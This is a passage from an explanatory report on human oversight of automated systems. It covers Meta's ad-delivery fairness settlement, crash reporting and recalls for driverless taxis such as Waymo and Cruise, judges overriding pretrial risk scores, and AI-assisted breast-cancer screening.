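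Imana and colleagues also tested a simpler method than VRS. They split a $20 budget equally among Black men, Black women, White men and White women and ran a separate campaign for each group. In the vast majority of comparisons, this reached more people in every group than VRS did, at a lower cost per person. Equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions, however. Meta would also have to split the budget itself, because landlords may not target housing advertisements by race, and spending explicitly by race might raise legal objections that VRS avoids. Still, the test suggests that much of the reach lost under VRS came from Meta's design rather than from the goal of equal delivery. The settlement gave Meta no reason to look for a better design, because it set no limit on lost reach or higher costs.

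### Meta's position and its voluntary promise

Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) presents VRS as an important step towards fairness and cites the reviewer's verification as support. Meta does not appear to have replied publicly to the 2025 evaluation. It could fairly point out that it met the targets the government accepted and that the government never asked it to preserve reach.

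Meta also chose to extend VRS to employment and credit advertisements, which the settlement did not cover. Peter Romer-Friedman, a civil rights lawyer who had brought several cases against the company, told ProPublica that eliminating algorithmic bias was "a question of will" and had never been one of feasibility.

Imana and colleagues found that the voluntary version did much less. They ran the hair-product advertisement under each label. Black users received 60% to 65% of impressions without VRS and 43% to 44% under the housing label, close to the estimated baseline of 42%. Under the employment and credit labels they received 55% to 60%, so the gap from the baseline stayed above 10%. The test covered only one advertisement on three lists, but the company and the basic technology were the same, and only housing had a target that a court could enforce.

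### After June 2026

The settlement's term was due to end on 27 June 2026. Public sources do not make clear what happened then, or whether VRS still runs. The Justice Department's page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists no reviewer's report after the fifth, although the agreement called for one every four months throughout the term. Guidehouse may have written later reports that the department did not post there.

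If the term ended on schedule, the settlement no longer requires Meta to meet the targets. The Fair Housing Act still applies to housing advertising, and the government's promise not to sue over the same allegations lasted only for the term. A new lawsuit over later conduct therefore seems possible, but the government would first have to persuade a court that the Act covers Meta's delivery algorithm.

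Researchers could repeat the paired test to find out whether VRS still has an effect. The 72 advertisements in the main experiment had a combined budget of $1,440.

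## Driverless taxis, crash reports and remote staff

Researchers could test Meta's system from outside by buying some advertisements, but nobody can test a driverless taxi by arranging crashes, so American regulators rely largely on companies to report the crashes that happen. The largest American operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet. Its driverless taxis now drive more than 4 million miles a week, according to EVwire (2026).

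The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, has detailed rules for a car's equipment but none for how well its software must drive. The equipment rules are poorly suited to driverless cars. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) reports that Zoox, a robotaxi company, needed exemptions from parts of eight standards, including those on windscreen wipers and rear visibility. In July 2026 NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million partnership to gather data for the first performance standards. Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026) quotes NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, as promising "strong enforcement oversight while we create performance requirements".

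Until those standards exist, NHTSA mainly relies on its power to act on defects. Federal law requires a manufacturer to recall vehicles with a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, and crash reports are one of the main ways NHTSA finds such defects.

### What triggers a report

NHTSA first issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting in 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), applies to named companies and covers crashes on public roads if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. It also covers driver-assistance systems that need an attentive human driver, under slightly narrower criteria. The deadlines for driverless cars are as follows.

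| What happened in the crash | When the company must report it |
|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle needed towing | Within five days of learning of the crash |
| None of these, but property damage probably exceeds $1,000, or there was less damage and the driverless car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the following month |

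A company must report a crash that its car contributed to, even if the car touched no one. It must also report unverified allegations, including those it learns of from the news. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* estimate that companies will report about 5,425 crashes of automated vehicles a year.

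The 2025 amendment relaxed the order by giving companies more than one day to report the most serious crashes, after NHTSA found that its own follow-up often took several days to begin. Companies also no longer have to file a monthly report when they have no crashes to report. This saves paperwork, but a company that files nothing may have had no crashes or may have failed to report them, much as a New York employer with no posted audit may be exempt or in breach.

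The order doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drive, so the published crash counts are not adjusted for mileage, as NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns. A company with 50 crashes may be safer than one with 10 if it drove ten times as far. Anyone who wants to compare them has to get the mileage elsewhere, often from the companies themselves.

### From a report to a recall

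A serious report can lead NHTSA to open an investigation, ask the company for data and press for a recall. Companies usually file recalls themselves, though NHTSA can order one. For a driverless fleet, a recall usually means a software update, which the cars may have received before the company files the recall.

Investigators can also examine how a car behaved in a crash that ended relatively well. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports Waymo's account that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo estimates from its model that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough near a school at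 drop-off time.

That is a reasonable thing to investigate even if Waymo's model is right. Braking equally hard over the same distance reduces the square of a car's speed by the same amount, in this case at least 17² − 6² = 253. A car that started at about 16 mph or less and braked the same way would therefore have stopped before reaching the child. The comparison with a human driver at 17 mph does not address whether either should have been going that fast.

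### Why deaths give a slow answer

Suppose a fleet drives *n* miles without a death. If the chance of a death is *p* per mile, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*pn*). The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the bound is about 3/*n*. (The same formula shows how little a small medical pilot with no injuries can prove.)

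*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) used a benchmark of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers in the United States. Setting 3/*n* equal to that rate gives *n* of about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Driving that far without a death would show only that the fleet is probably no worse than human drivers. One death would raise the 3 in the formula to about 4.7 and the requirement to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, a researcher would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone was an impractical way to demonstrate safety and that developers needed other methods.

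Injuries are much more common than deaths. The benchmark from the same period is 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a fleet with no injuries would need 3.9 million miles to show that it matched human drivers. The table uses Waymo's own figures, as reported by EVwire, for the 220 million miles its cars had driven by March 2026. The approximate counts are calculated from the reductions EVwire gives. The expected number of deaths is based on the national rate, which may not suit city streets.

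| Harm | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 2.4 | Too few to compare |
| Crashes with a serious injury or worse | 48 | 3 |
| Crashes in which an airbag deployed | 370 | 67 |
| Crashes with any injury | 860 | 155 |

With 2.4 deaths expected, a fleet of average human drivers would still have none about 9% of the time. But it would almost never have only three serious crashes if 48 were expected. Waymo cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and someone in another car died. A fair comparison has to treat such deaths the same way for human and automated drivers.

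Insurance claims also accumulate faster than deaths, and they come from people outside the company. In a 2024 study, Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re counted two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected for human-driven cars. However, injured people can take a long time to claim, and some never do.

Neither measure establishes the death rate, because fatal crashes may differ from those that cause minor injuries. Fatal crashes often involve high speeds, so a fleet that mostly drives slowly provides little evidence about them. Both measures also leave out near misses and obstruction. A patient may die because a taxi blocked an ambulance, even though there was no crash to report. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that NHTSA told developers in July 2026 that it had found a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other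 first responders.

### Waymo compared with human drivers

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covers 56.7 million miles without a driver and divides crashes into eleven types. The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes and state estimates of the miles people drive. Human Progress lists the main results as 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, 92% fewer crashes involving pedestrians and 82% fewer involving cyclists. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury.

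Waymo's staff chose the methods and the company benefits from the result, so independent checks are valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, published one in July 2026. Streetsblog (2026) reports that IIHS found Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, close to the 82% in Waymo's latest figures. The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco.

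The San Francisco figure may reflect differences in which crashes reach the police. Many human drivers don't report a scraped bumper, but federal rules require Waymo to report even minor crashes. Comparing all of Waymo's crashes with only the human crashes that police recorded therefore makes Waymo look worse than it is. Researchers can adjust for unreported human crashes, but overestimating them makes Waymo look better than it is. Comparisons of injury and airbag crashes are less affected by this problem because people are more likely to report serious crashes.

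Crash rates also depend on where the cars drive. Waymo puts the human rate of serious-injury crashes at 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix, so a benchmark that did not match the fleet's mix of cities could be badly wrong. Waymo also limits its comparison to surface streets, so it provides little evidence about freeways. A driverless taxi between fares has nobody inside to injure, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver. Some of the reduction in injuries may therefore come from taxis being empty when they crash, though this doesn't explain the large reductions for pedestrians and cyclists.

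On this evidence, Waymo's cars very probably injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the streets where they operate. However, the average covers many software versions, so a fault in a new one can go unnoticed among tens of millions of earlier miles.

### What Cruise left out

A crash involving Cruise, then General Motors' driverless taxi company, showed how much crash reporting depends on companies being honest. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

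Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA but omitted the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, said Cruise had also failed to show it the part of the video with the dragging. The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise disputed the DMV's account. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise recalled the software in November.

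The financial penalties came later:

- $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates taxi services in the state
- $1.5 million to NHTSA, with a corrective plan and additional reporting
- $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department, in which Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation

These add up to about $2.1 million. NHTSA's share was roughly 1% of the maximum it can now impose for a related series of violations. The suspension probably hurt Cruise much more, because it stopped the company's driverless service in California, and General Motors ended its funding of the robotaxi business in December 2024.

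Even if nobody had discovered the omission, the statistics would have counted the crash as one collision with one injured pedestrian, and the initial impact would have looked like mostly another driver's fault. The statistics would not have shown that the software had started moving the car with a person underneath it, which was the defect NHTSA needed to know about. Larger fines would make lying riskier, but routine access to the car's video and sensor records after serious crashes would help more, because a regulator could then check the company's account.

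### The stopped school buses

All American states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025 Waymo cars in Atlanta and Austin repeatedly stopped for such buses and then drove past them.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, explains the cause. Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. As a result, a car stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and move off while the stop arm was still out.

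The crash reports contained no sign that Waymo's cars were passing stopped school buses. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of a news report about a Waymo that drove around a bus in Atlanta as children got off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists one incident, no crashes and no injuries. Since the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA judged that similar incidents had probably happened before. Waymo's monitoring identified an event on 22 September in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had fully retracted. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events.

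Waymo updated the software between 5 and 17 November and decided on 2 December to file a recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions, but a lack of collisions in so few incidents is weak evidence of safety. The Austin school district eventually documented 23 illegal passes. Even if none of them caused a collision, the 3/*n* rule would put the upper bound on the chance of one at about 13% per pass, which is unacceptably high. Injury data would have identified the danger only after cars had hit children.

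The update did not end the violations. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the Austin district asked Waymo to stop operating while children got on and off buses, and that Waymo refused. By 1 December, two weeks after the update was complete, Waymo had received its 20th citation in Austin. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March.

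Waymo can fairly say that human drivers also pass school buses, and its safety board considered how often they do before deciding on the recall. But those drivers act individually and for their own reasons, whereas a software fault can affect thousands of cars at once, and the company can fix it in all of them. A traffic rule is useful here because it identifies dangerous behaviour whether or not anyone gets hurt.

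### The person in Michigan

Driverless taxi companies employ remote staff to help when a car's software has low confidence in how to proceed. They usually give information or advice while the software keeps driving. Unlike a human on the loop, they usually get involved only when the software requests help, so they may never learn of an error that the software does not detect.

This human layer failed in one of the school bus incidents. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up children. The software sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. These facts come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National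 Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

The software's first response was right, and the human made it worse. This was a wrongful override like the one in the hospital example, except that the software had prompted the agent for an answer. The NTSB has not yet explained why the agent answered as they did. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Because a wrong "no" could kill a child and a wrong "yes" causes only a short delay, an operator could meanwhile require two agents to agree independently before a car passes anything that might be a school bus, as the EU requires for some face matches.

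Remote staff can also help after a crash. In Santa Monica they called the emergency services and directed the car to the kerb, according to Land Line.

There is little public information about remote staffing. In 2023 Cruise said that it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, and that its cars were receiving help 2% to 4% of the time. If one assistant served 20 cars and each needed help 3% of the time, independently of the others, two or more would need help at once about 12% of the time. Sharing assistants across a large fleet shortens the queues, but only while the requests are independent. In December 2025 a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo said afterwards that its cars had sent remote staff a spike of requests to confirm what to do at dark junctions, and that the resulting delays added to the congestion.

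No operator appears to publish how often its remote staff give wrong answers. Operators could measure this by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into the real requests they send to staff. NHTSA could ask for the results, since it has invited comments on remote assistance for new federal guidance.

### Notices for a car without a driver

In September 2025 police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because there was no driver to receive it. California had already passed a law to deal with this, AB 1777, effective 1 July 2026. It lets police issue a *notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance* to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV. The law sets no fixed fine, so its effect depends on what the DMV does with the notices.

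The DMV has shown that it will act before anyone gets hurt. In November 2026 it barred Waymo from the state's freeways after the company's cars repeatedly entered active construction zones, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo then halted freeway driving across the country. In June it had recalled 3,871 vehicles over the same kind of problem, although it had not yet finished a remedy (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from cars entering closed freeway lanes, so a limit based on injuries would not have triggered the ban. Public accounts do not make clear whether police notices contributed to the ban.

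Notices add evidence that crash reports lack, but an officer has to see the violation. Austin's count of illegal passes was unusually good because its school buses carry cameras. A rise in notices could mean that the cars are driving worse, driving more or attracting more police attention, so the DMV would need mileage figures to interpret it. The DMV would also have to judge how serious each violation was, because a U-turn on an empty street and a pass beside children leaving a bus would each produce one notice.

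## Judges and pretrial risk scores

Waymo's remote staff respond to requests for help from the software. Governments more often use the reverse arrangement, in which software advises a person who makes the decision and can reject the advice. American courts have worked this way for years when deciding whom to release before trial, so researchers have been able to measure, over thousands of real cases, whether judges' overrides improve decisions.

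### What the judge sees and decides

Soon after an arrest, a judge or court official decides whether the accused person can go home to wait for trial, and on what terms. The official may accept a promise to return, require a deposit (cash bail) or, in some places, order detention. The decision is meant to get defendants back to court and prevent new crimes while jailing as few people as possible.

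A pretrial risk score estimates how likely a person is to miss court or be arrested again if released. The philanthropic foundation Arnold Ventures funded one such tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). It uses the person's age, current charge and criminal history, but not race or sex. It gives one score from 1 to 6 for missing court, another for a new arrest, and a warning flag for violence. A separate formula turns these scores into a recommendation, and each county adapts that formula to its own resources and tolerance of risk. The recommendation is therefore partly a policy choice, and two counties could treat identical scores differently. New arrests are an imperfect measure of new crimes, since police miss many crimes and arrest some innocent people.

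Judges usually see information that the risk tool doesn't use. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied a large mid-Atlantic city with its own risk tool. The report that judges receive there also describes the charges in detail and notes whether the defendant is homeless, shows signs of mental illness or seems to threaten a victim. Judges generally decide from this report, before a video hearing that usually lasts less than five minutes. They can override the tool's recommendation for any reason.

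### The outcomes nobody sees

To evaluate an override, a researcher needs to know what the defendant would have done if released. If the judge detained the defendant, nobody finds out. The judge's decisions therefore determine which cases have a known outcome, a difficulty known as the *selective labels problem*.

Suppose a tool recommends detaining 200 people. The judge overrides it for 100 of them and detains the other 100.

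| Defendants | In the court's records | If she chose well | If she chose badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 released against the recommendation | 20 missed court | 20 missed court | 20 missed court |
| 100 detained as recommended | No outcome | 40 would have missed court | 10 would have missed court |

The judge may have released the safer half of the defendants, or she may have released the riskier half, in which case releasing the others instead would have halved the number of missed court dates. The records are the same either way, so nobody can tell from them whether overriding the risk scores helped.

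Harsh overrides leave even less evidence. If the tool recommends release and the judge detains the person anyway, that person can't miss court, so the override never looks like a mistake. A judge who relies only on visible mistakes will therefore find out only when she was too lenient.

### How chance fills the gap

A court can avoid this problem by showing judges the score in a random half of cases. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues work out what such an experiment can show.

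Suppose a judge handles 1,000 cases with the score and 1,000 without it, and releases 750 people in each group. Police later rearrest 150 of the people released without the score and 140 of those released with it. The score has prevented 10 mistaken releases.

The score has also prevented 10 unnecessary demands for bail, even though nobody knows how the people who faced bail would have behaved without it. Cases were assigned to the groups at random, so each group contains about the same number, *H*, of people who would have stayed out of trouble. The judge demanded bail unnecessarily from *H* − 600 people without the score and *H* − 610 with it, so the difference is 10 whatever *H* is. We can therefore tell how many mistakes the score prevents without knowing how many the judge makes in total.

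This works only if the score affects defendants solely through the judge's decision. If defendants learned their scores and behaved differently as a result, that would distort the comparison.

### The trial in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran this experiment with the PSA. Court commissioners, whom Ben-Michael and colleagues call judges, chose between cash bail and a *signature bond*, which lets a person go home without paying anything. The researchers analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from the trial's interim data.

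| Tool's recommendation and commissioner's decision | Score withheld (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Tool recommended bail, commissioner chose a signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Tool recommended a signature bond, commissioner chose bail | 89 | 70 |
| Both chose bail | 149 | 173 |

Commissioners agreed with the score in about 76% of cases when they saw it and 70% when they did not. The share of people facing cash bail was 25% to 26% in both groups. Seeing the score did not measurably improve decisions, as there was no significant change in mistaken releases, unnecessary bail or the two combined when new arrests were the outcome. Ben-Michael and colleagues report the same for missed court dates and new violent crime in a longer 2024 version of the paper.

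These cases were only about 40% of those in the trial, but the findings were similar in the final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). Commissioners moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for a new arrest, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner saw the score and 58% when the commissioner did not. But police rearrested 28% of defendants in the group with scores and 27% in the group without, a difference that could easily be chance. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly between the groups either.

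Danser and colleagues offer two explanations as their best guesses. One is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County, since people with high scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low ones. The other is that bail itself made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would behave badly on a signature bond but not on bail. If that is right, even a commissioner with perfect foresight could prevent misconduct by no more than that 5%. The trial therefore shows that the score did not help, but it is a weak test of how well people can override a good tool when the decision matters more.

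An average of zero can also hide changes that offset each other. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Imai, Jiang and colleagues' first analysis of the trial, found only suggestive evidence that the score made decisions more lenient for women at every level of risk and stricter for men it rated as risky, widening an existing gap between the sexes. A county that checked only the overall figures would not have seen this pattern.

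### How the tool would have done by itself

No group in the trial had its bail decided by the tool alone, so researchers can only put limits on how well the tool would have done. A rough version of the calculation uses the cases where the commissioner did not see the score, in which the tool and the commissioner disagreed about 284 people. The commissioner gave a signature bond to 195 of them for whom the tool recommended bail, so the court knows how they behaved. If police rearrested a quarter of these 195, which was the rate for the whole sample, about 146 were not rearrested and would have faced bail unnecessarily under the tool.

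The outcomes for the other 89, for whom only the commissioner wanted bail, are unknown. In the best case for the tool, all 89 would have stayed out of trouble, and the commissioner would have demanded bail unnecessarily 89 times, still well below 146.

Ben-Michael and colleagues do this more carefully and also find that following the PSA automatically would have substantially increased unnecessary demands for bail. It would not clearly have reduced mistaken releases. For new arrests, their results favour the judge whenever an unnecessary demand for bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a mistaken release. Below that ratio the results are inconclusive, and they found no ratio at which the tool was clearly better.

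They also gave Llama 3, an open language model, the same information about each defendant, and it too was harsher than the commissioners. Llama 3 dates from 2024, so this is weak evidence about current models.

### Ninety per cent of judges

Judges in the mid-Atlantic city worked in shifts, so which judge a defendant got was close to random, although the city did not randomise scores. Angelova and colleagues used this to study 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

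The researchers compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been arrested again if she had instead released the 80% with the lowest scores. This separates skill from leniency, because a judge who ranked defendants exactly as the tool does would match it at any release rate.

Some of the defendants with the lowest scores were in jail, so their outcomes were missing. Angelova and colleagues filled this gap by comparing judges. Cases were assigned almost at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Suppose 16% of released defendants misbehave under judges who release 80%, and 15.35% under judges who release 90%. Extending that trend in a straight line to judges who release everyone gives 14.7%, which estimates the misconduct rate if all defendants were released. The researchers'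 actual estimate was also 14.7%, and they repeated the exercise for defendants below each cut-off score.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. On average, the judges' discretion added 2.4 percentage points to the misconduct rate among people released. About 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though that estimate has a standard error of 14 points. The 90% figure barely changed when the researchers weighted offences by their cost to society, and they repeat it in the *Review of Economic Studies* version of the study.

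The averages support the random comparison. Of the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% misbehaved, compared with an estimated 14.7% if judges had released everyone. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of those they jailed would have misbehaved if released. This figure is rough, because a small error in the 14.7% estimate would change it a lot, but it suggests that judges jailed a safer group than they released.

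### What the better judges did differently

The other 10% of judges did better than the tool. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for people with similar scores, so a court could not identify them by counting overrides. Experience, sex, race, party, a law degree and past work as a prosecutor did not predict which judges did better. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but there were so few judges that this could easily be particular to one city.

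The better and worse judges differed in how they used information that the tool lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the worse ones put more weight on demographic factors such as race. Court data showed that the worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, even though that case contained almost no information about the next defendant.

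Better judges also used cash bail less and ordered treatment or counselling more often. If counselling helps people return to court, some of these judges may have looked like better forecasters only because they chose more useful conditions, though either skill would benefit a county.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

In Dane County, Wisconsin, the human judge made fewer unnecessary demands for bail than the PSA would have, while in the mid-Atlantic city the tool outperformed nine in ten judges. The places and tools differ. The city had developed its tool on its own defendants, whereas the PSA seems to have predicted poorly in Dane County.

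The studies also measure different things. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's actual recommendations, which depend partly on the county's threshold for recommending bail. Angelova and colleagues removed the effect of the threshold by holding the release rate fixed. A tool can rank defendants well and still recommend bail for too many of them. A judge who often overrides such a tool may be correcting a bad threshold while making the ranking worse. A county can correct the threshold in every case by changing the formula, without relying on each judge to notice the problem.

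Neither result suggests that giving judges risk scores does much good. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of the research on AI and judicial decisions, concludes that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Who takes the blame

Ben Green thinks requirements for human oversight can make matters worse. Crick cites the 2022 version of Green's review, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). The false reassurance Green describes lets an agency adopt a tool it would otherwise have struggled to defend. When the tool causes harm, the agency can blame the front-line employee who was supposed to catch the error, rather than the managers who bought the tool or the firm that built it.

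Before an agency uses a tool, Green would require it to justify using an algorithm for that decision at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. A policy stating that judges may override the score would not be enough. The public would then review the agency's case and decide whether to approve it.

Research on Kentucky suggests that recommendations can also protect judges from blame. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not in others. Recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the risk predictions had not changed, so the judges had learned nothing new about the defendants. Albright thinks a recommendation reduces judges' liability for mistakes. A judge who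 releases someone on the tool's advice can point to that advice if things go wrong.

This fits Green's account better than it first appears, because a judge who is protected by following the tool and exposed by departing from it has a reason to follow it even when she suspects it is wrong. Public pressure doesn't seem to fix this. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed.

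Green's proposal has two difficulties. First, it requires proof for the new arrangement but not for the old one, and judges who do worse than a random draw could not meet his standard either. A county that rejected every unproven tool would keep the judges' existing errors. Second, proof takes a long time to obtain. Dane County began randomising cases in mid-2017. The summary of the final report is dated January 2024, six and a half years later, and a vendor could replace its software several times in that period.

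Even so, Dane County comes closer to what Green wants than most places, because it measured the score's effect instead of assuming that a commissioner's freedom to ignore it was a safeguard. Given the trial's results, the county would struggle to justify the PSA as a way to reduce crime or jail time, although the trial found no harm from it either.

### The wrong scores in Allegheny County

Evidence in favour of human review comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A tool gives them a risk score for each report. For a time, a technical fault made the tool miscalculate some of its inputs, so staff saw incorrect scores.

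De-Arteaga and colleagues, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), used the fault to examine whether staff followed the scores blindly, and found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, the fault affected inputs about families' previous contact with child welfare services. Staff had enough autonomy to look up the correct history and take it into account.

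This is good evidence that people don't always defer to machines. Staff may still have missed many of the errors, though, and following wrong scores less often doesn't establish that more children were safe. But the county would have done worse if the scores alone had decided which families to investigate.

The hotline staff also had an easier task than the bail judges because they could compare the score with a record of the facts it was supposed to reflect. A bail judge who overrides a working tool has no such record and must predict better than a formula fitted to thousands of earlier cases. People seem to be considerably better at noticing that a score is based on incorrect facts than at predicting outcomes from accurate information.

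### When an override is likely to help

An override is most likely to help when the reviewer has relevant information that the tool lacks, or can check the information it used. For example, a judge who learns that the defendant was in hospital on the day of a missed hearing has a good reason to discount that part of the score, but feeling uneasy about a defendant after a bad case the day before is not a good reason for an override. Courts could ask judges to record a reason for each override so that researchers can find out which kinds of reason are associated with better results.

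The reviewer also needs time and real freedom to disagree. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports that in his own research, tools designed to give quick, direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time. People who had come to rely on them missed even obvious errors. He wants agencies to test whether staff can still detect failures after long exposure to a tool. Allegheny's staff passed an accidental version of this test. An agency could run the test deliberately by planting errors in past cases.

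According to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), people who learn the right answer after each case get better at judging both their own accuracy and the AI's. Bail judges can get this feedback only for people they release, and perhaps only if the court tells them. A court could use the method from the mid-Atlantic study to give each judge an estimate of how her decisions compare with the tool's at the same release rate.

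Angelova and colleagues found that judges' skill in overriding risk scores persists, since a judge's results in the first half of her cases predicted her results in the second half fairly well. But most of their estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to establish who was good. A court that used one set of figures to decide which judges may override the scores would probably take the power away from some who were using it well.

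## Breast-cancer screening with fewer human readings

When a radiologist overlooks a breast cancer, it usually grows, causes symptoms and appears in a cancer registry. Screening programmes therefore learn more about their mistakes than bail judges, who never find out what the people they detained would have done if released. This lets researchers judge a combination of AI and human reviewers by what later happens to the women screened. MASAI, a large Swedish trial, did this with an arrangement that cut human readings by almost half.

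### One reader or two

European screening programmes normally use *double reading*, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). In Sweden, either radiologist can send a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together whether to *recall* the woman for further tests. Only about one in 200 screened women is found to have cancer, so radiologists spend most of this time confirming that women are healthy. Many countries also have too few breast radiologists.

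In the trial described in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), an AI system called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, Transpara also marked suspicious areas.

The radiologists could see the score from the start, but they had instructions to read the scan themselves before displaying the marks. The system put an extra flag on scans in roughly the top 1% of risk. Radiologists were supposed to recall women whose scans had this flag unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

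Hernström and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the score early, hoping they would look harder where cancer was likely and raise fewer false alarms where it was unlikely. The researchers call this a "beneficial bias". It conflicts with the independence that the British parliamentary committee wanted from reviewers. The trial could test whether the arrangement helped patients.

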